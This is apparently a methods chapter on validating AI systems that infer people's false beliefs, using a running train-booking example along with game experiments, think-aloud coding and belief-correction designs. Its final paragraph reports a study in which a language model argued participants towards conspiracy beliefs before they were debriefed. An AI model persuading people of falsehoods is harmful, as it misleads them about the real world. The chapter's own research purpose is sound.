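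If that is right, asking the question removed the mistake that an assessor would have wanted to record. The estimates are uncertain because beliefs are hard to infer from actions, and the figure of 0.89 is especially imprecise, with a standard error of 0.29. The evidence that behaviour changed is stronger. *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, the journal version (Rutstrom and Wilcox, 2009), reports that the change appeared only in the early rounds and only among players with very unequal payoffs.

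Rutström and Wilcox list four other groups of researchers who found that asking about beliefs changed how people played, and three who found no significant effect. They suggest that asking makes a difference when a person's first impulse conflicts with what she would conclude on reflection. In their game, the impulse comes from the big prize. For the traveller who has typed "the 9:10" every week for a year, it would come from habit, and asking her "When does it get in?" could be enough to make her stop and check.

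The unpaid guess had no significant effect compared with no question, so a quick, simple question is the natural remedy. The answer is less informative, though, because a guess doesn't show whether the person is 55 or 95 percent sure. Researchers can also leave a random part of the sample unasked and compare what the two groups do next. This needs more participants, and it shows how much asking changed behaviour on average but not whose answers it affected. The MindCraft researchers describe no games without questions. Players' answers about what their partners were making agreed around 12 percent of the time at the start of their games and over 60 percent by the end. Working together probably explains much of this rise, but being asked every 75 seconds also gives players a good reason to start paying attention to what their partners are making.

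The assessor could instead ask after the task is over, when the questions can no longer affect how it went. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, name such after-action surveys as the main alternative to SAGAT. But people then have to remember what they believed, and they may already have learned how things turned out. Having people voice their thoughts throughout the task, which the next section covers, avoids asking about any particular belief.

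### When the question gives the answer away

People can learn from what the assessor chooses to ask, even without much reflection. Asking "Does the 9:10 train still get in before eleven?" suggests something has changed. Offering a choice between 10:50 and 11:20 shows them the right answer as one of the options. If the assistant asks only when it suspects a mistake, regular users will learn that being asked means they have got something wrong. Their first answer may be honest, but it will describe a belief they formed after reading the question.

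Both game studies avoid the last problem by asking on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone is mistaken. An assessor checking a travel assistant could question a random sample of users, including many whose requests look sensible. The assessor could also ask about several things at once, such as the fare, the platform and the arrival time, so that none of them stands out. These methods interrupt users more. If 5 percent of users hold the false belief, the assessor has to question 2,000 people at random to find about 100 who do. The assessor can question more of the users whose requests look suspicious and correct for this in the results, provided that users can't tell why they were chosen.

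Asking a user about arrival times once will probably make her think about them next time, so only her first answer about any one belief is unaffected by earlier questions about it.

### When people don't act on what they say

An honest answer may still not describe the belief behind an action. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games, each with three options per player, and say what they expected their opponents to do. In almost half of the games, on average, people did not choose the best option given their stated beliefs. Their answers also showed more strategic thinking than their choices, as if they understood the games better when answering questions than when playing.

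In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) found that a model that used players' stated beliefs predicted their choices better than two models that didn't use those beliefs. In an earlier summary of the research, *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Real Beliefs*, they say that to the extent that people act on beliefs about their opponents, they act on the ones they state.

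Wolff and Folli collected figures from several such experiments. Choices fitted stated beliefs 52 percent of the time in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's study, 75 percent in Nyarko and Schotter's, and 89 percent in the most consistent study collected. The first two figures can't be compared directly, because the first study's games had three options and the second's had two. Random choices would fit stated beliefs a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. As a share of the possible improvement over chance, the two results are 28 and 50 percent respectively, so the number of options doesn't explain the gap.

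Rutström and Wilcox ran their experiment partly to check Nyarko and Schotter's result, and they found the opposite for the players with unequal payoffs. Estimates based on how the partner had played so far predicted these players' choices better than their own stated beliefs did. Rutström and Wilcox argue that people may have no direct access to the beliefs that guide their actions, so when asked, they have to estimate those beliefs much as an observer would, and can get them wrong.

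Ben, in the earlier case, would say without hesitation that the bridge is closed, yet he drives towards it. An assessor who judges belief by people's answers has in effect decided that belief follows considered judgment, and will mark a system wrong for saying that Ben thinks the bridge is open. It is safer to record answers and actions separately, and to analyse the cases where they conflict as a separate group. This leaves fewer cases with a clear label, but discarding the others would make the test easier, because people who say one thing and do another are probably the hardest to read.

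### Answers made up on the spot

People often answer questions they have never considered. When asked when her train arrives, the traveller who picked it by its departure time may say "about ten to eleven, I suppose", and her answer doesn't show that she has only just thought about it.

Wolff and Folli found that such answers can be unstable. Their participants chose one of four boxes and won money if a randomly selected person from an earlier experiment had chosen a different one. They then stated how likely that person was to have picked each box. Seven seconds later, with no new information, 58 of them stated the probabilities again. They did this in six rounds, and only five people rated the same box least likely both times in every round. Over half of the 58 changed their least likely box in at least three rounds. Across all rounds, participants rated the same box least likely both times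 in 57 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent if they had answered at random.

Part of this may be due to the wording. The researchers introduced the second question by saying they wanted to know whether estimates change over time, and they acknowledge that this could have encouraged people to change theirs. But people whose choice of box had fitted their first answer were more likely to repeat that answer. Wolff and Folli explain this with a model in which a person draws a probability from a range of possibilities each time she needs one, rather than having a single probability in mind. Her answers and actions agree if the range is narrow, but may not if it is wide.

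Asking twice is a useful check. If the traveller says 10:50 both times, the assessor has more reason to think she held the belief all along, while two different answers suggest that she had no settled view. It also helps to ask how sure she is. In another of Wolff and Folli's experiments, people who said they were more certain of their stated probabilities were more likely to have acted in line with them.

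Both checks have drawbacks. A second question may make her think her first answer was wrong, and if she is trying to be consistent she may repeat an answer she has just invented. Putting other questions in between makes this less likely but takes more of her time. The assessor can also let her reply "I hadn't thought about it". That reply would identify the traveller who is new to the city, but someone who took the train every week last year might also give it, because she wasn't thinking about the arrival time as she typed. The assessor would then wrongly record that she didn't hold the false belief.

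## Having people think aloud

An assessor can learn what the traveller expects without asking about the train, by having her say whatever goes through her mind as she books. Psychologists call a record of what she says a think-aloud protocol. If she says "nine-ten, gets in at ten to eleven, fine", she has stated the belief while using it, and nobody has hinted that arrival times matter.

An unprompted remark is also better evidence than an answer. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the classic defence of the method, Ericsson and Simon (1980) compare three ways of learning that someone solving a problem was aiming at an intermediate goal, X. She may say "yes" when a researcher asks whether she used X, she may name X when he asks whether she used any such goals, or she may say as she works that she is trying to get X. She could say "yes" without remembering anything, and she can tell even from the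 more open question what the researcher hopes to hear. If she mentions X unasked, it is hard to explain how she came up with it unless she had it in mind.

Think-aloud protocols can also correct labels that researchers infer from behaviour. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) asked trick questions, such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. Many people say first, but the answer is second. Psychologists usually assume that people who answer correctly stopped to reflect and that people who fall for the trick did not. Byrd and colleagues listened to people work through the questions aloud and found that 19 to 31 percent of responses didn't fit this assumption.

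### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

Ericsson and Simon start from short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to at any moment. They distinguish three levels of verbal report. At Level 1, she says words that are already in her head. At Level 2, she puts something else into words, such as a mental picture of the station. At Level 3, she has to do extra thinking to produce the report, for example because someone asks for her reasons. They predicted that Levels 1 and 2 might slow her down but wouldn't change the course of her thinking. They expected Level 3 to change it, because it makes her attend to things she would otherwise have ignored. In one experiment they cite, teenagers who had to say aloud how the figures in a reasoning test were alike or different did better and took longer than teenagers who said it silently to themselves.

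The assessor should ask the traveller to say what she is thinking, but never ask why she is choosing that train, because looking for a reason might lead her to check the timetable.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the prediction in 2011 by pooling 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people giving verbal reports with people working silently. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, and every kind of report tended to slow people down. Double and Birney's *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019) describes an exception, a study in which older adults who thought aloud gained about 11 IQ points on a test of abstract patterns. Younger adults didn't, and nobody has established why.

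The largest single experiment fits the general pattern. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. On the problems that a silent group also attempted, they solved 49 percent and the silent group solved 53 percent, a difference just short of statistical significance. They took about seven seconds longer per problem, but the same problems were hard for both groups.

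Unchanged performance is only partly reassuring, because thinking aloud could still make a person doubt the belief being assessed. A traveller might book just as competently as she would in silence, but hear herself say "gets in at ten to eleven" and wonder whether it does. Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, asked 44 people how thinking aloud had affected them during half an hour of online research about the gut and the brain. Their answers described 21 effects, some contradictory. Five people said it helped them focus, and three said it broke their concentration. Six said it made them more aware of how they were thinking, and one wrote that describing a search strategy aloud led them to second-guess it. As with direct questions, the assessor can check for such effects by having a randomly chosen comparison group book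 in silence.

### Reasons given afterwards

People's explanations of their own behaviour have proved much less reliable. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when asked, almost everybody denied that it had affected them. In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They could recall most of the pairs, but explained their answer with reasons like "My mother uses Tide".

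Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for the causes of their behaviour pick whatever cause seems plausible instead of retrieving it from memory. But they grant that a person knows what she is attending to, and knows her plans and feelings better than an observer does. Their evidence therefore undermines "I booked the 9:10 because I thought it got in before eleven", which is a claim about the link between belief and action. It is much weaker evidence against "it gets in at ten to eleven", said while booking.

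Ericsson and Simon reply that in many of these studies, researchers asked questions that participants could not have answered from memory, often some time after the event. People can't remember why they acted differently from another group of participants, for instance, because they never made that comparison. The same objection applies to asking the traveller what she would have booked had she known the new arrival time. She never considered that question, so she has to work out an answer.

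In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found people explaining choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 percent including those they mentioned later. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had actually chosen, such as its smile, when the face in front of them was solemn.

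Raters who didn't know which reports followed a swap found those reports as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest, so an assessor can't pick out invented reasons by how they sound. But the participants weren't thinking aloud as they chose, so the result is weak evidence of what they would have said at that moment. It is a reason not to rely on showing the traveller her ticket the next day and asking why she wanted that train.

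What people say during a task can match their actions very closely. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated their rule on each trial and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But habit has little influence when people sort cards by a stated rule. The match would probably be worse for Ben, who kept driving towards the closed bridge.

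### Running a session

1. **Instruction.** Ask the traveller to say everything that goes through her mind, as if she were alone in the room, without explaining or justifying it.
2. **Practice.** Wurgaft and colleagues had people solve two easy puzzles aloud first. Someone testing a travel assistant should practise on an unrelated task, such as planning a meal, so that the practice doesn't draw attention to arrival times.
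3. **Neutral prompts.** When Choi and Arguello's participants fell silent, the moderator said only "please keep talking". Wurgaft and colleagues used software that checked every 20 seconds whether the person was speaking.
4. **Transcription.** Keep the timing and a recording of the screen, and check the text against the audio. The speech-to-text program that Wurgaft and colleagues used sometimes turned silence into phrases like "Thank you."
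5. **Segmentation.** Divide the transcript into short units that each make one point, before anybody codes it.
6. **Coding.** At least two people, working separately and without knowing what the system attributed, mark each unit as evidence for the belief, against it or silent. Byrd and colleagues' raters had a similar option, "indeterminate", and judged each response before learning the participant's final answer.
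7. **Agreement.** Calculate how often the coders agree beyond what chance would produce, and only then have them settle their differences.

The usual statistic for the last step is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of units on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most of what people say while booking a train has nothing to do with any one belief. Suppose two coders each mark 90 percent of the units "silent" and the rest "for", and they agree on 90 percent of all units. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent, so kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

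People who rate think-aloud responses are observers too, and they agree less when they have more to interpret. In Byrd and colleagues' study, agreement on a version of kappa for several raters was 0.82 for whether a participant had mentioned already knowing the questions, 0.59 for whether she had reconsidered her first answer, and 0.43 for whether she had voiced a reason.

### Coding the train booking

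In this invented transcript, the coders are looking for the belief that the 9:10 arrives before eleven.

| What she says | Code | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Thursday, meeting's at eleven." | Silent | Concerns only the meeting |
| "So the nine-ten, same as always." | Silent | Shows a habit, not an expected arrival time |
| "That gives me ten minutes to spare." | For | She can have time to spare only if the train arrives before eleven |
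| "Hang on, didn't they change the times?" | Against | She doubts the old time |
| "No, that was the other line." | For | She dismisses the doubt |
| "Window seat. Okay, book it." | Silent | Adds nothing about arrival |

By the time she books, she holds the false belief. But if she had stopped after the fourth line, the coders should have recorded her as unsure. She may have had that doubt only because she heard herself say the third line.

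The second line is the easiest to miscode. A coder who knew that the system had attributed the false belief could easily take "same as always" as evidence that the traveller holds it, but a traveller who knows the new time and wants to sit with a colleague might say the same thing.

### What she doesn't say

Without the three middle lines, the transcript would record only silence, though her belief might be the same. Ericsson and Simon explain that as people practise a task, its steps become automatic and stop passing through short-term memory, so people have nothing to report about them. They also cite observations that people, including chess grandmasters considering moves, tend not to mention information that leads them straight to an action. Both points apply to someone who has taken the 9:10 every week for a year. She is least likely to voice the assumption she takes most for granted,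 so her silence doesn't show that she lacks it. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's 1945 warning that a protocol is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out.

Silence can even raise the probability that a person holds the false belief. Suppose that 20 of 100 travellers who ask for the 9:10 believe it arrives before eleven, and only five say anything that shows it. The other 80 know they will be late, and half of them mention it because being late is worth a remark. Of the 55 silent travellers, 15 hold the false belief, which is 27 percent, compared with 20 percent of the whole group. If the assessor took silence to mean that a traveller did not hold the belief, a system that correctly identified all 20 mistaken travellers would appear to be wrong about 15 of them.

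Prompting reduces silence but doesn't remove it. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the task. The assessor can instead choose a task that brings the assumption out, such as planning the whole morning, including how to get from the station to the meeting. Asking "When does it get in?" after she finishes booking may also reveal the assumption. The assessor should record silent cases as unknown until other evidence settles them.

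### Language models as coders

Two of the researchers on the Game of 24 study took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes each to code 50 trials by hand, turning each transcript into a diagram of the steps the player had considered. At that rate, coding all 4,947 usable trials would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, coded them in under two hours for $74.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared seven language models with the two human coders on those 50 trials by counting the changes needed to turn one coder's diagram into the other's. Every model agreed with the humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although the best models came close. The choice of model affected at least one finding. In Claude's coding, players were more likely to succeed when they set one intermediate goal than when they set none (65 against 53 percent). With two other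 models as coders, the patterns involving such goals were weaker or not significant.

The human coders belonged to the research team that wrote the ten worked examples in the models' instructions, so the check measures how well the models learned that team's way of reading transcripts. Software could also catch some of the models' mistakes, such as faulty arithmetic, but no such program exists for a phrase like "same as always".

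Later projects on coding conversations and written comments, rather than think-aloud speech, give some idea of how closely models and people agree. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), the researchers decided before seeing any scores to use a model only if its agreement with the human answer key came within 0.05 of the agreement between two human coders. But the key contained only items on which both humans had agreed, so it left out the hard cases. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), the best of four small models reached a kappa of only 0.50 with a human coder. Trained human coders can also disagree with each other. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), three of them had an overlap of 0.52, on a scale where 1 means identical codes, after three rounds of practice together.

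The coder and the system under test may also make the same mistakes, a risk specific to validation that none of these checks covers. Both may be language models, perhaps even the same one, and both may wrongly infer a settled belief from "nine-ten, same as always". *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that language models imitating students who think aloud are too coherent and too confident. This gives some reason to think that models may also read too much coherence into other people's fragmentary remarks.

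Suppose there are only two possible labels, and the coder mislabels 10 percent of travellers while the system mislabels 20 percent. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 2 percent of travellers, and the system will match the coder 74 percent of the time. If they share errors and are both wrong about 8 percent, it will match the coder 86 percent of the time. The system's true accuracy is 80 percent in both cases, so its agreement with the coder understates its accuracy by 6 percentage points in the first case and overstates it by 6 in the second.

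To tell which is happening, the assessor needs people to code a random sample of transcripts without seeing either model's output. The sample has to include cases where the two models agree, because checking only their disagreements would miss every error they share.

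## Controlling what people are told

An assessor who questions travellers or listens to them think aloud may have to wait a while for one of them to be mistaken. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz followed 20 two-person teams in a video game where one partner had written descriptions of the targets and the other had the binoculars. A language model identified 1,447 gaps and mismatches in their conversations between what the partners seemed to think. The most common kind was an omission, where one partner knew something that the other apparently didn't. False beliefs appeared in fewer than a fifth of the team records, and usually no more than twice in an eight-minute level.

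Researchers can avoid the wait by producing the false belief themselves. In an information manipulation, they decide what each target sees or hears. They might show last year's timetable to half of a group of travellers and this year's to the other half, ask everyone to book a train, and test whether the assistant can tell the two halves apart. If they assign the timetables at random, they know who received the false information without asking anyone. No other check on real people comes as close to knowing the belief in advance. But they know only what information each person received, and the person may not have believed it.

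### Swapped markers in a search-and-rescue game

Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, tested a model on teams of three people playing Minecraft. Each team had 15 minutes to search a collapsed office building and treat as many victims as possible. Players talked over voice chat and could leave numbered blocks near a room to show what was inside. Before the mission, each player received a legend explaining the numbers. Two players received legend A and the third received legend B.

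| Marker | Legend A | Legend B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No victim here | Regular victim here |
| 2 | Regular victim here | No victim here |
| 3 | Critical victim here | Critical victim here |

Nobody told the players that their legends might differ. When a teammate left a 2 outside a room, the player with legend B would think the room was empty and might walk past someone who needed help.

The numbers mean only what the players use them to mean, so legend B is not wrong in the way an old timetable is. The player with legend B has a false belief about what her teammates' markers mean, and they have the same kind of false belief about hers. The researchers call her the mistaken one because she is in the minority.

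### How the model worked

The model, called ToMCAT, uses two kinds of evidence: whether a victim is visible on each player's screen, and whether the player puts down a marker 1 or 2. From these it infers four things that it can't observe:

- whether each player has noticed a victim
- which legend each player received
- which legend the team as a whole has adopted
- which of the three players is the one with legend B.

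The central part of the model is the probability of a marker given the first three of these:

Pr(marker | victim noticed or not, player's legend, team's legend)

Each condition has two possible values, which makes eight combinations. The researchers used training missions to estimate how likely players were to choose each marker in each combination. ToMCAT then applies Bayes' rule as the mission goes on.

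In a simplified example with invented numbers, players follow their own legend 80 percent of the time and the team has no shared legend. At first, each player has a one-in-three chance of being the one with legend B. Player 1 sees a regular victim and puts down a 1, which follows legend B, so the probability that she has legend B rises to 67 percent. Then player 2 sees a victim and puts down a 2, which follows legend A. That lowers player 2's probability of having legend B to 5 percent and raises player 1's to 76 percent, although player 1 has done nothing new.

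The second step works because of the model's assumption that exactly one player has legend B. The model's other assumptions are that the team's shared legend never changes, that players use the markers only in the two ways described, that all players behave alike in the same circumstances, and that players notice every victim on their screens and remember each one for about five seconds.

ToMCAT had a big advantage because it started with the information that exactly one player was misinformed. It only had to identify that player, so the test could not measure how often it would raise a false alarm about a team whose legends all matched. An assistant reading a request for the 9:10 has no such guarantee. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that in real life an agent may have to work out for itself how people's information differs. A stricter test would include teams with no misinformed player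 and not tell the model which teams those were.

### Five out of twelve

Soares and colleagues first tested ToMCAT by cross-validation on 52 missions, repeatedly fitting it to some of the missions and testing it on the others. It correctly identified the player with legend B in about 34 of the 52 missions, an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Someone guessing would do that well less than once in 100,000 attempts, so the players' markers contain information about their legends that the model can use.

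The researchers also had human observers judge 12 other missions, and compared their final answers with ToMCAT's at the same point. ToMCAT scored 0.41, which is five out of 12, and the observers scored 0.33, or four out of 12. The probability of getting five or more right by guessing is

1 − Σ C(12, *k*) (1/3)^*k* (2/3)^(12−*k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 4,

which is 0.37. Someone who picked a player at random each time would do at least as well as ToMCAT in more than a third of such tests. The 12 missions don't show that the model fails either, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.65 would get five or fewer right about 8 percent of the time.

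The paper's abstract describes ToMCAT's accuracy as "significantly better than chance and comparable to inferences made by human observers". The comparison with chance comes from the 52 missions and the comparison with observers from the 12. Since the observers scored 0.33, accuracy comparable to theirs is comparable to chance.

The observers' score of 0.33, or four correct answers in 12 missions, is slightly better than guessing, but with so few missions the difference means little. The researchers combined three observers' answers and counted a three-way split as wrong. Three people guessing independently would name three different players in 2 cases out of 9, and a majority of them would name the right player in only 7 out of 27, or 26 percent, which is about three missions in 12.

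A larger comparison gave a different result. *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the parent experiment, in which 64 teams played two missions each. On 24 missions held back for testing, human observers inferred the marker meanings more accurately than any of six artificial agents. The observers could hear the players talking, whereas ToMCAT did not use speech. People may therefore be better at this task than the 12 missions suggest, and an assessor should not treat matching a handful of observers on a small sample as an achievement.

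### Information given and belief held

Soares and colleagues say that ToMCAT infers which player received legend B, because they can check that. A player can receive the legend without holding the belief it was supposed to produce. She may misread the legend or forget it, though forgetting matters less here because the legend stayed on her screen. She may hear a teammate say "one means empty" and realise that their legends conflict. Or she may go along with the meaning the others are using.

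If she does adopt their meaning, she no longer has the false belief, but the answer key still lists her as the player who does. Soares and colleagues used only each team's first mission partly for this reason. They expected teams to carry a shared meaning into the second, which could make the original legends impossible to infer. Players can also adopt a shared meaning within a mission. If the player with legend B has given it up by the end in 30 percent of teams, a system that reads everyone's current beliefs perfectly will find nobody mistaken in those teams and have to guess, so it will score 80 percent on average.

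Some people ignore the information researchers give them. Freeman and colleagues also gave each player a map showing the victims and rubble in a different part of the building, and asked the agents to infer who had which map. The agents did not reliably improve at this as the mission went on. Other researchers on the programme found that players often didn't use the maps, so their movements may have given few clues about which map they had.

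People can also learn what researchers have withheld. Huang and colleagues (2023) report an earlier experiment from the same programme, in which 57 people each played alone. A device beeped once near a room that held only low-risk victims and twice near a room that held a high-risk one. The researchers explained the beeps and the different values of the victims to one group, only the values to a second group, and neither to a third. Observers identified a player's group correctly 61.7 percent of the time and three artificial agents did so 64 to 80 percent of the time, while guessing would be correct about 33 percent of the time.

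The device worked for everyone, so a player who had heard no explanation could still work out what two beeps meant. An observer who then said that the player knew would be right, but wrong according to the key. Conversely, one player from the fully informed group saved whichever victim he came to first throughout his first mission, and an observer concluded that he had neither kind of training. He did not show that he understood the beeps until the later missions.

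Withholding information leaves people ignorant rather than giving them a false belief. A validation study of false-belief attribution needs both conditions, so the travel study should include a third group that receives no arrival time. An assistant that distinguishes travellers with the old timetable from travellers with the new one may only be detecting who lacks the right time. If it can also distinguish travellers with the old timetable from those with no arrival time, it is detecting something specific to the false belief.

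Knowing what a person has read is not enough to predict how her opinions will change if we don't know what she thought beforehand. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. They had six language models predict how each person's views changed. None could do so faithfully without the person's actual starting view, and none correctly ranked the comments by how convincing people found them.

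Researchers can control the facts and still ask people what they believe. In *Beyond Idealized Cooperation*, a small pilot study, Venkatesha, Seefried and colleagues had six people play a game in which some of them secretly worked against the rest. After each round, every player reported what role they thought each of the others had. The researchers knew the real roles, so they could see who was mistaken about whom. Over nine rounds, none of the four cooperative players settled on the truth about one particular saboteur, though one player suspected him for two rounds before changing her mind. The four also differed widely in how many of their allies they recognised, although they all had the same role.

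### The highest score a perfect system could get

When researchers score a system against what people were told, even a perfect system can't get a perfect score, because what people are told doesn't always match what they believe. Suppose 100 travellers receive the old timetable and 100 the new one. In the first group, 80 come to believe that the 9:10 arrives before eleven. In the second group, five believe it too, perhaps because they remember last year's times and only skimmed the new ones.

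| What they received | Hold the false belief | Don't hold it | A perfect belief detector's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old timetable | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| New timetable | 5 | 95 | 95 |

A system that is right about all 200 people will agree with the assignment in 175 cases and score 87.5 percent. For two groups of equal size, the score of a system that is right about everyone is (*h*₁ + 1 − *h*₀) / 2, where *h*₁ is the share of misinformed people who hold the belief and *h*₀ is the share of correctly informed people who do.

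A score above the ceiling would suggest that the system is detecting the assignment in some other way, such as through a difference between the web pages the two groups saw. Freeman and colleagues' software recorded each player's legend in the same stream of messages as the player's moves. Anyone who tests a system on such data has to remove the assignments first.

If the assessor can estimate *h*₁ and *h*₀, it is also possible to work out how well the system detects the belief itself. Let *s* be the share of believers to whom it attributes the belief, and *f* the share of non-believers to whom it wrongly does so. If it attributes the belief to a share *r*₁ of the misinformed group and *r*₀ of the other, then

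*r*₁ = *h*₁*s* + (1 − *h*₁)*f*

*r*₀ = *h*₀*s* + (1 − *h*₀)*f*

and subtracting the second equation from the first gives *s* − *f* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*h*₁ − *h*₀). Say the system attributes the belief to 74 of the travellers with the old timetable and 14 of those with the new one. Its score against the assignment is 80 percent. But *s* − *f* is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80, and putting that back into the second equation gives *f* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.90. So the system is right about 90 percent of the travellers' beliefs.

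This correction assumes that the system treats people with the same belief alike, whichever timetable they received. That may not be true. A traveller who received the old timetable and noticed something odd about it might ask the assistant whether it is current. Her question would make her easier to classify than a traveller who simply read the right time.

### Manipulation checks

Researchers use a manipulation check to find out whether a manipulation worked. The check can test whether the person took in the information ("What arrival time did the timetable give?") or whether she believes it ("When will your train get in?"). A traveller could answer the first question correctly and still suspect that the timetable is out of date, so only the second question gives an estimate of *h*₁. However, the second question asks about belief directly, so it has the same problems as other direct belief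 questions.

*Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) warns that a check can affect people as well as measure them. It may prompt thinking that would not otherwise have happened, and so strengthen or undo the effect of the manipulation. Asking the traveller about the arrival time might fix the old time in her mind or make her doubt it. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues) notes that even questions that only test attention make people more attentive and systematic in later tasks, although they did not remove the survey effects tested in that study.

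Huang and colleagues used a check that was meant to change what people knew. Their players took a test on the rules they had been taught, and anyone who got a question wrong went back to the training slide and tried again. Most passed within two attempts. This is a good way to make sure that people know something, but it would be a strange way to plant a false belief, because a traveller who had to repeat "10:50" until she got it right would be surer of the old time than almost any real traveller, and would know that the study was about arrival times.

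Kane and Barabas (2018), in *No Harm in Checking*, nevertheless defend asking factual questions about the experiment to learn whether people in online studies are paying attention. Without some check, a low score could mean either that the system failed or that participants hadn't read the timetable.

Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez suggest pilot tests and behavioural measures as less troublesome alternatives. Both suit a validation study. The assessor can give the two timetables to a separate sample of travellers and ask them when the train arrives, which provides *h*₁ and *h*₀ without questioning the people on whom the system is tested. Or the assessor can record something those people do, such as what time they order a taxi for. The system must not have access to that behaviour, because its answers will be checked against it.

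Some researchers drop everyone who fails a check. In a validation study, this makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes people who skim, forget or have doubts, as real users do. It is better to report the results both with and without the people who failed.

### Correcting a belief to see whether the choice changes

Planting a belief tests whether the system can tell what someone believes, but it is a weaker test of whether the belief led to the request. To test that, researchers can find people who may already be mistaken, tell a random half of them the truth, and compare what the two halves do.

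Economists often run experiments that change what people know while leaving the facts alone. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) surveys these studies. Researchers can't change how much an education will earn someone, for example, but they can tell students how much it earns and see whether this affects their decisions about school.

An assessor could take 200 travellers whom the assistant has flagged as believing the old timetable, tell 100 of them the new arrival time, and send the other 100 a message about something else, such as seating. If 60 of the first group and five of the second change their bookings, the information made a difference to about 55 percent of them. The assessor should then do the same with travellers whom the assistant did not flag. If the difference among them is only 8 percentage points, the assistant is picking out people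 whose choice depends on the missing fact, but not if it is also 55.

The result describes groups, so it can't show which of the 60 would have changed their bookings anyway, or which were merely ignorant of the arrival time. Haaland and colleagues recommend measuring beliefs before giving the information, for a related reason. In one study they describe, researchers told people where they stood in the income distribution. Some had placed themselves too high and others too low, so the correction moved them in opposite directions, and an overall average could have hidden both effects.

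Prior beliefs also help to show why people changed their minds. If travellers reconsider simply because someone contacted them, those who already knew the right time should react about as much as those who were half an hour off. If the correction works by changing beliefs, travellers who made larger errors should react more. Haaland and colleagues say that researchers often take this second pattern as evidence of a real change in belief.

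If a traveller sticks with the 9:10 train after the correction, asking about the belief again shows whether they distrusted the correction or had another reason for their choice. But asking twice creates a pull towards consistency, and it may also lead people to give the second answer they think the researcher wants. Haaland and colleagues cite two studies, one on economic risks and the other on political attitudes, that found little sign of bias from asking beforehand. They also suggest wording the second question differently, or asking about a related belief.

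The right comparison groups also let researchers separate the effect of a correction from the effect of merely thinking about the subject. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) had people rate their agreement with ten financial misconceptions without telling them that these were misconceptions. In one of its studies, some participants then talked to a language model that tried to change their belief, and others talked to one that discussed the belief without trying to correct it. A third group wrote down their own reasons for the belief, and a fourth defined financial terms. A travel study could similarly ask one group to look over their booking again without giving them any new information.

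### Ethics and the beliefs that researchers can plant

Giving someone a false belief usually involves deceiving her, or at least letting her be misled. The search-and-rescue researchers kept the harm small by choosing a belief that mattered only inside the game. A travel study could do the same with an invented city and imaginary meetings. Giving someone a false arrival time for a real journey would be much harder to justify.

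Participants can consent after reading a truthful but general description of the study, and learn the details later. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), participants read on the consent page that they would judge whether news statements were true or false. At the end, each participant saw a list of every claim they had rated, with the correct answers. This list is more useful than a general statement that some of the material was false, because it shows people which beliefs to give up.

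*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports a riskier experiment. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and a language model then argued for or against it. Afterwards, the researchers told the participants it had deceived what had happened, and a second conversation corrected every false claim the model had made. The experiment shows that researchers can push people towards false beliefs about the real world, but these participants started out undecided, and half an hour in a study can't reproduce the reasons committed believers have for their views.

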